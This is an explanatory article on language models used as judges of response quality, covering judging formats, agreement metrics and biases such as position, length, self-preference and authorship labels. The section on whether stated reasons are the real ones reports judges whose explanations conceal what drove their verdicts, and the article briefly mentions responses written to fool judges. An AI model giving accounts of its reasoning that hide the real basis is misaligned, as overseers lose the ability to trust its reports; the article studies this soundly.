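# Language models as judges of response quality: the limits of judging by reading alone, and the case for checking with tools

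## How a language model judges a response and what the verdict is used for

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People often ask it for things that have no single right answer a simple script could match, such as an essay, a summary, advice about a rash or a mathematical proof. For a long time, developers had to pay people to read such responses to find out whether they were any good. Developers now have language models do much of that reading. A judge is a language model used to score or compare responses, or to decide whether to accept them, and the responses may come from the same model. Most judges are text-only, which means they reach a verdict by reading and by reasoning in words. A tool-assisted judge can also run code, search the web or open files before it decides.

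*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its name, "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model), and was the first systematic study of it. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, from travel writing to coding. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. On MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, and OpenAI's GPT-4 compared the same answers from six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human 85% of the time, while two humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

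That figure did much to make the practice accepted, but it slightly overstates the judge's reliability. With ties counted, agreement was 66%, compared with 63% between humans. The six models also ranged from GPT-4 itself to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for badly matched ones, and people usually need a judge for closely matched models.

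### One judgment from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to explain, in one sentence of at most twelve words, why the sky is blue, and three responses come back:

- A: "Air scatters blue light more than red, so blue comes from everywhere."
- B: "The sky is blue because air molecules scatter short wavelengths of sunlight more strongly than long ones."
- C: "The sky is blue because it reflects the colour of the ocean."

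A is true and exactly twelve words long. B is also true and arguably explains more, but it is seventeen words long. C is twelve words long but false.

To get a verdict, a program first fills in a template that has instructions at the top, followed by the user's question and the response or responses, with markers showing where each begins and ends. In their template for comparing two answers, Zheng and colleagues tell the judge to be impartial, to consider criteria including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail, and to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names. This list of criteria is a loose rubric. A tighter one would assign points to each requirement, such as two for correct physics and one for keeping to twelve words.

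The judge then writes a short explanation, followed by a verdict. A language model produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on everything before it, so this order lets the verdict draw on the explanation. If the verdict came first, the explanation could only justify it.

The last step is to extract the verdict. The template requires it in a fixed form, here a letter in double square brackets (A, B, or C for a tie), and a few lines of code find the brackets and discard the rest. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, however, 3.8% of the outputs from an early Claude model had the wrong form, and whoever runs the program has to decide whether to retry or drop such cases. A leaderboard or a training run normally receives only the letter or the number, without the judge's explanation.

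### Scoring one response, choosing between two, choosing among several

In pointwise judging, the judge sees one response and scores it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical template that asks for reasoning before a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. A judge that does not count the words in Response B might well give it a 9. It might also give Response A a 9, and then the scores would not distinguish the two. Zheng and colleagues expected this weakness, and also expected absolute scores to shift more than comparisons do when the judge model changes.

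In pairwise judging, the model compares two responses and picks the better one. Listwise judging has it pick the best of three or more.

Pointwise judging of N responses takes N calls to the model. Comparing every pair takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, which is three for the sky example, or six if the judge sees each pair in both orders to guard against favouring whichever response comes first. Sorting algorithms normally need fewer comparisons, but they assume that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that judges' preferences can be circular, with C beating A. It also summarizes other trade-offs from earlier work. Pairwise verdicts tend to agree better with humans, but length and tone affect them more, whereas pointwise scoring is more vulnerable to responses written to fool the judge. Listwise judging gives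 the judge the most context and takes about as much computation as pointwise judging.

### With a reference answer and without one

A judge without a reference answer has to supply the right answer itself, so it needs the correct physics to reject response C. If the template includes a reference such as "air molecules scatter blue light more strongly than red", the judge only has to detect that C gives a different explanation. The reference doesn't help with B, whose fault is its length.

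A model can misjudge answers to a question it can answer correctly itself, as an arithmetic example from Zheng and colleagues shows. A customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, which comes to $280. One response gave $115 and the other $295. GPT-4 got $280 when asked the question on its own. As a judge, it correctly wrote out 100 + 90 + 90, but then took the sum, 295, from the second response and declared that response right.

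On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the responses in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary template. Telling it to solve the problem first cut that to 6. The number fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call, without seeing the responses, and then pasted its solution into the template as the reference. This is a very small test of an old model, but it distinguishes between a judge lacking the correct answer and a judge being swayed by the responses it reads.

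A larger, newer experiment in Lin (2026), *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, supports the same conclusion. Six inexpensive model configurations graded answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Lin measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers, with 1 meaning that the judges are interchangeable. On twelve questions, reliability was 0.880 when the judges had both the official answer and detailed marking criteria. Removing the criteria left it at 0.888, but removing the official answer as well lowered it to 0.628 and raised scores by 7.4% of full marks. Lin had no human graders for comparison, only blank sheets, which always scored zero, and the official answers, which scored 0.99 on average, so the result concerns consistency more than correctness.

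When a judge has a reference and the answer is short, it may only need to decide whether two expressions mean the same thing, and judges do this well. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), a judge of this kind checked answers to a hard academic test and agreed with a human reviewer on 120 of 124. But a reference isn't always available. The examining boards in Lin's study publish none for essays and translations, so the judge has to assess those without one.

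### What people do with the verdicts

The most visible use of these verdicts is in benchmark scores, which companies and buyers use to compare models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 6,000 factual questions on which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each answer with a reference and labels it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference is 24.8. An answer of "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. The headline index is 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions, so each correct answer that the judge wrongly labels incorrect lowers a model's score by a thirtieth of a point. Sixty such errors, one per cent of the questions, lower it by two points, which is a lot on a test where the best model at launch scored 4.8 and only three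 of 36 scored above zero. The ranking stays the same if these errors affect all models equally, but it can change if the judge mislabels one model's answers more often because of how they are phrased.

In best-of-N selection, a model generates N responses and the system keeps the one the judge ranks highest. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on fresh competition problems, used a pairwise judge to pick among a model's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) compares every pair of proofs and uses a statistical model to turn the wins and losses into ratings. With 256 proofs, there are 32,640 pairs to compare, while a knockout tournament needs only 255 comparisons. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) uses a knockout to cut 256 proofs to 16, then makes 32 separate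 pointwise judgments of each remaining proof.

A mistake here discards a good answer the model had already produced. In a knockout, one bad comparison can eliminate such an answer, although *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) reports that early exits of strong candidates were rarely a problem in practice. The mistake affects only that one question, and even a perfect judge cannot help if all N responses are wrong.

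Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well. The model generates responses to a prompt, a scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. Where the goal is to please people, the scorer has usually been a reward model. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers make one. They copy the language model and train the copy on pairs of responses in which people chose one and rejected the other, until it outputs a single number r for any response. Training fits these numbers so that the probability of people preferring response 1 to response 2 is e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂), which means a response that scores one point higher than another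 has a 73% chance of being preferred. A judge can replace the reward model, but it writes out reasons before giving the number.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, prints the template for such a judge, which is used on tasks where no program can verify the answer. The judge receives the conversation, the response and a reference answer, writes a brief explanation, and gives a score from 1 to 10. The template also allows full marks for any valid variation on the reference, which is sensible but leaves the judge to decide what is valid. The judge's errors carry over into the model being trained. If the judge keeps overlooking word limits, training makes overlong answers like B more likely on future prompts, even after the judge is no longer in use. Training also finds and reinforces whatever else the judge overrates.

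The fourth use is reviewing systems that the public already relies on. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna et al., 2026) audited the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, using 3,474 answers to health questions. Physicians wrote 41,180 criteria in advance, and GPT-4.1 decided whether the answers met them. In 2,065 cases the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those answers contained it. The verdicts depended heavily on how the criteria were worded. Of the answers with a general criterion that they contain no incorrect information, 93.4% passed it, yet 28% of those that passed made one of the specific claims the physicians had warned about.

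Here, if a judge passes a bad answer, dangerous advice stays in place and the report shows no problem. Rejecting a good answer is less dangerous but can still make a product look worse than it is. Agnoli and colleagues also used a separate automatic classifier to test whether the pages cited by an Overview supported its statements. The classifier found support for 47.1% of the statements. It was known to be too strict, and after the researchers corrected for this, their estimate rose to 56.7%.

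### How to test a judge

That correction was possible because people had checked a sample of the classifier's verdicts by hand. Testing a judge always means collecting gold labels, which are verdicts that the testers treat as correct, and counting how often the judge matches them. Gold labels come from people or, where the task allows, from an answer key or a program. Judges were meant to avoid the expense of collecting such labels. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of up to $500 an hour for cancer specialists, and describes teams that will use a judge only if its estimated reliability clears a threshold set beforehand.

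Take an invented test of 100 responses, of which 80 are correct and 20 wrong.

| | Gold label: correct | Gold label: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the gold label. Here the judge accepted 76 correct responses and rejected 10 wrong ones out of 100, so its accuracy is 86%. The other ten wrong responses, which it accepted, are false accepts. The four correct responses it rejected are false rejects. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct, 76 of 86, or 88%. Recall is the share of correct responses that the judge accepted, 76 of 80, or 95%.

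Most people want a judge to catch errors, and this judge caught only 10 of the 20 wrong responses. Its recall for errors is 50%, even though the numbers above look healthy.

Accuracy hides this because most of the responses were correct to begin with. A judge that accepted everything without reading would score 80%. Cohen's kappa corrects for such luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

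Chance agreement is how often the judge would match the gold labels if it assigned its 86 acceptances and 14 rejections at random. Both would be "accept" with probability 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.688 and both "reject" with probability 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.028, for a total of 0.716. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.716) / (1 − 0.716), or about 0.51. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and the judge that accepts everything gets exactly 0. The correction is also large on real tests. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a kappa of about 0.48 for a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench.

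Errors of both kinds also distort any failure rate that the judge reports. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, work with the relation

measured failure rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

where TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of good responses that it flags by mistake. For the table above these are 0.50 and 0.05, so a true failure rate of 20% shows up as 14%. Now suppose the developers improve the model until only 5% of its responses fail. The same judge reports 7.25%. It was too kind to the bad model and is too hard on the good one, and an improvement of 15 points looks like one of less than 7.

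Agnoli and colleagues' hand check provides real figures to compare with the invented table. Of 100 statements, people judged 67 to be supported by their sources, while the classifier labelled 54 as supported. They disagreed on 19 statements, 16 of which were false rejects. The classifier's "supported" labels were correct 94% of the time, but it applied that label to only 76% of the statements people judged supported. Kappa was 0.61.

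### Matching taste and detecting errors

A judge's score on any test depends on what the gold labels record, which differs among the best-known test sets. In MT-Bench, the labels record which answer a person preferred.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) contains 350 pairs of answers and records which answer in each pair is correct. The pairs cover knowledge (154), reasoning (98), mathematics (56) and coding (42), with questions taken from existing tests that have checkable answers. The researchers sampled GPT-4o repeatedly on each question and kept the questions it got right only some of the time, so both answers in a pair come from the same model and look alike. A judge sees each pair in both orders, and it counts as a mistake if the judge contradicts itself. In 2024 many strong models did barely better than guessing, but the best judges of early 2026 exceed 95%.

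RewardBench consists of about 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, and a scorer passes an item if it gives the chosen one the higher score. Most of the choices have a checkable basis, such as a bug in the rejected code. But some pairs come from MT-Bench ratings, and in part of the safety section the chosen response refuses a dangerous request. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the format harder by including only one right response among four, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%. In its factuality section, two language models had to agree on each label, and people spot-checked the results. A blind spot that both models share could therefore end up in the gold labels.

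Preference is a poor measure of correctness when the questions are hard. Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should first ask whether a response follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and only then whether its style is pleasing. Crowd workers short of time tend to go by style, because it takes no expertise to like a longer or more plausible-sounding answer. Preferences can also change. When Zheng and colleagues' human raters disagreed with GPT-4 and then saw its explanation, they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases.

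*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined why judges disagree, using 21 judges, about 50,000 pairs of responses, and 87 attributes such as specificity, clarity and correctness. Each judge picked the better response overall and, separately, the one with more of each attribute. On one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over the winner, yet all 19 rated the same plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the other more insightful. Across the data, judges that picked different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. They identified much the same differences but weighed them differently. This kind of disagreement is easy to reduce without changing the judges. When the researchers refitted the weights to a chosen set of reference labels, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%.

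The average hides weaker agreement about correctness. When judges picked different winners, they agreed on which response was more harmful 91.5% of the time, but they agreed on which was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time and on whose final answer was correct 66.0% of the time. One judge can reasonably prefer B for its fuller explanation and another A for its brevity, and a developer can tell them which quality to favour. When judges disagree about whether a final answer is correct, at least one has usually made a mistake, and giving correctness more or less weight does not show which one.

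## Biases and inconsistency in judges' verdicts

Some of a judge's mistakes are random, and the same comparison may come out right on a second try. Others are biases towards the response shown first, the longer response, or one the judge wrote itself. Random mistakes mostly average out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias skews a leaderboard or a training run in the same direction every time.

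Norman and colleagues looked for both in about 541,000 judgments. They collected these in March and April 2026 by running 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench (2,391 comparisons), JudgeBench (350) and RewardBench (2,981). They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words, to 0. To keep the judges comparable, they also switched off or cut short the built-in reasoning that many newer models do before answering, so the strongest judges might do better in normal use.

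### Agreement with people and with answer keys

These are the results for nine of the judges. On MT-Bench, agreement leaves out comparisons that the human rater called a tie.

| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench agreement | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 | 95.6% | 0.898 |
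| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 94.3% | 0.879 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 0.486 | 79.1% | 0.545 | 92.1% | 0.826 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 | 89.2% | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 94.0% | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 | 88.3% | 0.745 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.3% | 0.440 | 81.7% | 0.633 | 94.4% | 0.886 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 86.8% | 0.715 | 92.0% | 0.834 |
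| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 64.5% | 0.289 | 82.9% | 0.616 |

On MT-Bench, which records human preferences, all 21 judges score between 79% and 85%, and the best does no better than GPT-4 did in 2023. On JudgeBench, which records which answer is correct, they range from 64.5% to 96.4%. Between OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5.4 (March 2026), kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench. The MT-Bench gain is probably so small because people often disagree on those comparisons, which leaves little room for improvement.

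The JudgeBench percentages are somewhat high because Norman and colleagues scored only one verdict per pair. JudgeBench's own rule counts a pair as wrong if the judge contradicts itself when the two responses are swapped. A judge that always names a winner is right in one order and wrong in the other on each contradictory pair, so applying the rule would lower its score by about half the share of such pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro contradicted itself on 2% of pairs and would lose one point. GPT-4o-mini did so on 38% and would drop from about 68% to 49%.

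Judges' rankings changed a lot between tests. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 went from seventeenth to fifth. Eleven of the 21 judges moved at least four places between some pair of tests. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed in the top three on every test, though Claude Opus 4.6 missed doing so by just 0.001 on RewardBench. Some of this movement means very little, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench are on average 0.7 points of kappa apart, and with 2,391 comparisons the sampling error of each score is roughly twice that. Sampling error is far too small to explain Llama's drop on JudgeBench. Llama matches human preferences about as well as the best judges do, but is poor at telling which of two similar answers is correct.

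### How much of the "kappa deflation" is real

Norman and colleagues mainly argue that plain agreement overstates what judges can do. On MT-Bench, agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. They call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement.

Chance agreement cannot explain the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement of 0.849 and its reported kappa of 0.511 if the MT-Bench labels are balanced, as Norman and colleagues describe them. With two equally frequent labels, chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa would be (0.849 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.698. With three, kappa would be 0.774. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 0.69, which with two labels means that one of them is the right answer about four times in five.

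Ties almost certainly explain the mismatch between the agreement figure and kappa. The agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, but the discussion of kappa uses a chance level of one third, which makes sense only if "tie" is a third label. At that chance level, a kappa of 0.511 implies an agreement of 0.674, close to GPT-4's 66% in 2023 with ties counted. Two rows of the table also suggest that kappa includes ties. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 agree with people almost equally often on comparisons that have a winner (84.5% and 84.3%), yet their kappas are 0.486 and 0.440. If the kappas were calculated on those same comparisons, with two balanced labels, they would be nearly identical.

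Of the paper's headline gap of 34 points for Gemini, about 15 come from correcting for chance and about 19 from putting the ties back in, because the two figures it compares cover different sets of comparisons. RewardBench has no ties, and its gap is close to what the formula predicts: a score of 0.956 should give a kappa of 0.912, and the reported kappa is 0.898. The advice to report kappa is still sound, since 85% seems better than it is.

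A kappa near 0.5 on MT-Bench also doesn't mean that the judges are bad, because humans' agreement with each other is similar. Humans agreed 63% of the time with ties counted, and *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) gives 64.6%. At a chance level of one third, those figures correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.47, which are within the judges' range of 0.376 to 0.511.

Kappa is also uninformative when every gold label is the same. The usual program for loading RewardBench puts every chosen response first, so the gold label is always "A". Chance agreement then equals observed agreement, and any judge that makes a mistake gets a kappa of 0. Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the order of the responses to get usable kappa values.

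### Repeating a comparison, swapping the order, rewording the prompt

Test-retest reliability is how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when it gets the same prompt again. Norman and colleagues ran 17 judges three to five times on each item and measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but handles more than two sets of verdicts. The average alpha was 0.944 on MT-Bench and 0.913 on JudgeBench. They also cite earlier work in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

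The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the winner changes when the order of the two responses is swapped. Norman and colleagues define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins that go to the response shown first.

| Judge | Test-retest reliability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
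| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.954 | 0.057 | 7.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Qwen also gave the same verdicts on repeated runs more reliably than any other judge. This combination, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, is not very surprising, because a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly consistent and useless. Checking a judge only by running it twice will therefore miss position bias.

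MiniMax M2.7 shows the reverse. Its position bias is tiny, yet 18.1% of its verdicts change when the responses are swapped. The average bias is small because flips towards the first response roughly cancel flips towards the second. It was also the least consistent of the 17 judges when the same comparison was repeated, so some of the flips are probably noise.

The position-bias column should be read with caution. If every verdict names a winner, the bias can be at most half the flip rate, so Qwen's 0.192 would require at least 38% of pairs to flip, but the reported rate is 18.9%. MT-Bench allows ties, which may explain the mismatch, because when a judge often declares ties, the first response wins fewer than half the comparisons even if the judge favours neither position. The flip rates are safer to rely on, and by that measure Qwen is still worst on MT-Bench and second worst on JudgeBench.

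The order of the answers usually matters more when pairs are harder to judge. The median flip rate rose from about 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. A judge that cannot work out which answer is correct still has to choose, and the order can then determine its choice. The flip rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 fell instead, which is consistent with this explanation because these two models nearly always identify the correct answer.

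A flip rate includes both bias and noise, because some verdicts would have changed even if the same prompt had been repeated. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separate the two by sending each original prompt twice. Suppose a judge changes 10 verdicts in 100 when the prompt is repeated, and 26 when the responses swap places. They count the difference, 16, as the effect of the swap. This slightly understates the effect, because chance sometimes reverses a change that the swap caused. In their example, the true figure is 20.

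By this measure, on 439 questions, swapping the order of the responses changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's. For five judges released in 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, it changed between 1% and 6%. All seven judges had the same instruction to ignore the order, so the instruction alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Verdicts also vary with the wording of the prompt, which neither repetition nor swapping detects. Norman and colleagues used a single template, so their figures don't measure this variation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found, in a limited check on an adversarial set of 419 pairs, that different prompts left the ranking of model families unchanged and that stronger judges varied less. This evidence is reassuring but thin, and a larger change in wording can alter what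 the judge assesses, as the general and specific criteria did in the audit of Google's health answers.

### Why length seems to have stopped mattering when it has not

The simplest test for length bias correlates a judge's verdicts on ordinary pairs of responses with the difference in length between the responses. A correlation of 1 means that verdicts track length perfectly, and 0 means that there is no linear relation. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and all had correlations below 0.011. They conclude that length bias no longer needs to be the top priority when validating judges, at least under standard pairwise instructions.

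Yet padding a response still changes some verdicts. When Yang and colleagues added a fixed string of harmless filler to responses, about 13% of the MiniMax judges' verdicts changed.

Both results can be true because the tests measure different things. If a judge compares 100 pairs of responses, the longer one might win in 50 because it includes a step the other leaves out, and lose in the other 50 because it rambles. The correlation between length and winning would be zero, even though what filled the extra space decided every verdict. A padding test prevents these opposite effects from cancelling out by adding words to one response while keeping the content fixed. An unbiased judge should also favour longer responses somewhat if they are better on average in the test set, so zero correlation is not always the right target.

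Lukassen and colleagues padded the better and the worse response in separate tests. They used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two responses that reached the correct answer, one clearer than the other. Padding the worse response lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of verdicts for the better one from 86% to 72%, which is the classic bias towards length. For the 2026 judges, the same padding changed only 0 to 3 verdicts per 100 beyond chance. Padding the better response changed 10 to 19 of their verdicts per 100, and the typical share of verdicts for it fell from 97% to 85%. Judges have thus gone from rewarding padding to penalising it, but a test that pads only the worse response would miss the penalty and make them look almost perfectly robust.

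It is debatable whether this counts as a bias. The judges were instructed to disregard length, but a language model's padding may have made the clearer response the less clear one, and people did not re-rate the padded pairs. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that length preferences vary by judge, with Llama and two others preferring expanded responses, Claude leaning towards the shorter ones and GPT-4o neutral. When the shorter response had been cut off, all the judges chose the complete one 88% to 100% of the time.

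### Judges and their own responses

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) made self-preference a standard worry. It linked a model's tendency to favour its own summaries of news articles to its ability to recognize them.

A judge that often prefers its own responses isn't necessarily biased, because a good model's responses are often better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore takes the score a judge gives its own response and subtracts that response's gold score, so a high score for a good response doesn't count as bias.

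That correction still leaves a problem. The telling cases are those in which a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one. But a model that got a question wrong is also likely to be bad at judging it, and might have fallen for anybody's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this with a substitution. They took questions that the judge had answered wrongly and recorded the probability of its choosing its own answer over a better one. Then they replaced its answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. Self-preference is the difference:

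probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the older methods remained. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 33% of the time and other models' wrong answers slightly more often. The effect disappeared on the news summaries from the 2024 work. On one set of these, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries in 49% of cases and other models' inferior summaries in about 67%. The results for summaries rest on few examples (59 for GPT-4 on that set), and another model, GPT-5, determined which summaries were inferior.

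Some models, mostly larger ones, do favour their own answers, although the average hides this. On a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers. Several Qwen 2.5 models showed a similar gap.

A judge may also favour responses from its own model family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four open model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) compare responses from all four, though no judge saw its own responses. The fairer way to measure this bias is to compare different judges' support for the same responses. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's responses 62.0% support and the other judges gave them 54.4%, a gap of 7.6 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for the other families (46%) gives a larger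 gap of 16 points, but part of that gap reflects quality, since Qwen was the strongest family and the other judges also favoured its responses. That method also makes the Yi judge seem neutral, because Yi's responses were weak. The Yi judge gave them 49.7% support, while the other judges gave them 42.1%.

Each of the four model families gained 3.4 to 8.4 points when the judge came from the same family. Controlling for quality with human verdicts did not shrink this gain. Familiarity may be part of the cause. Text from the judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, measured per piece of text, and accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. These are older, smaller models, and their verdicts reversed on 55% of pairs when the responses swapped places. Still, the average gain of 6.7 points is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models at the top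 of AlpacaEval, a widely used leaderboard.

Telling a judge who wrote a response can itself bias the verdict. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, using a task with no correct answer. Self-preference disappeared when authorship was hidden. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. Removing names and labels is therefore a simple precaution, though it won't remove a preference for text that is easy to predict.

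### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

Developers often read a judge's explanation to decide whether to trust its verdict, and explanations can change people's minds, as they did with Zheng and colleagues' raters. It therefore matters whether the explanation describes what produced the verdict.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, attached invented labels to pairs of responses, for example dating one to 1950 and the other to 2025, then swapped the labels without changing the responses. On answers to factual questions, this moved GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points towards the response with the newer date, though none of its explanations mentioned the date. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the date either. The judges also favoured responses with labels such as "expert" and "human", and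 almost never acknowledged it. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of this kind, found no mention of the labels in any explanation.

On the factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, but both models' verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points. On creative writing, they hardly ever mentioned it. So the date label may have affected a verdict whether or not the explanation mentions it. Each condition had only 100 pairs, and all six judges date from 2024 or 2025.

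*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) examined judges' explanations in cases where the verdict stayed the same. The researchers had one language model write two paraphrases of a summary, then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarizing program. When the labels changed, much of the reasoning in the explanations from five small judges changed too, but this is weak evidence on its own because almost any change to a prompt changes the wording of the output. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards the label, which is stronger evidence, although the figure was 10% or less for three of the five judges.

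In another test, the judges first saw false labels and then the true ones, and 76% to 85% of their verdicts changed even though the texts stayed the same. Only 5% to 22% changed when the judge first wrote notes with quotations from the texts, the program froze those notes, and the judge scored the summaries from the notes alone.

Recent judges may be more open about such cues. Lukassen and colleagues print one reply from Claude Sonnet 5.5, which had been told that 90% of people preferred the worse answer. It mentions the claim, dismisses it and picks the better answer. The researchers did not measure how often this happens.

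### What has improved since 2023 and what has not

The best judges in 2026 have flip rates of 2% to 4%, far below the 25% to 50% in earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite. Lukassen and colleagues found that other weaknesses have also shrunk. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that most people prefer the worse response changed 15 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance, compared with at most 6 for the 2026 judges. When the final answer stayed correct, GPT-3.5 Turbo overlooked nonsensical reasoning in 35 of every 100 cases, compared with 2 to 10 for the newer judges.

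Judges' reactions to tone and citations have not weakened. When a language model rewrote the better response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the share of 2026 verdicts favoring it typically fell from 97% to 30%. Adding an invented citation to the end of the better response cut its share from 67% to 31%. Adding the same kind of citation to the worse response raised the better one's share to 89%, but this rise reflects a reaction to the citation rather than better judgment.

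How much this matters depends on the judge's purpose. An angry rewrite that opens with "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" is a worse answer for most readers, even if it contains the same sums. Both responses in the tone test were correct, so the judges weren't preferring false answers. Some of the citations were absurd, including a made-up remark by Nelson Mandela about a bird leaving its nest, and it is sensible to mark down a fabricated source. Nobody has shown that these judges would treat a real citation the same way. But a judge whose verdict can change with the tone is poorly suited to finding the clearer or more correct response.

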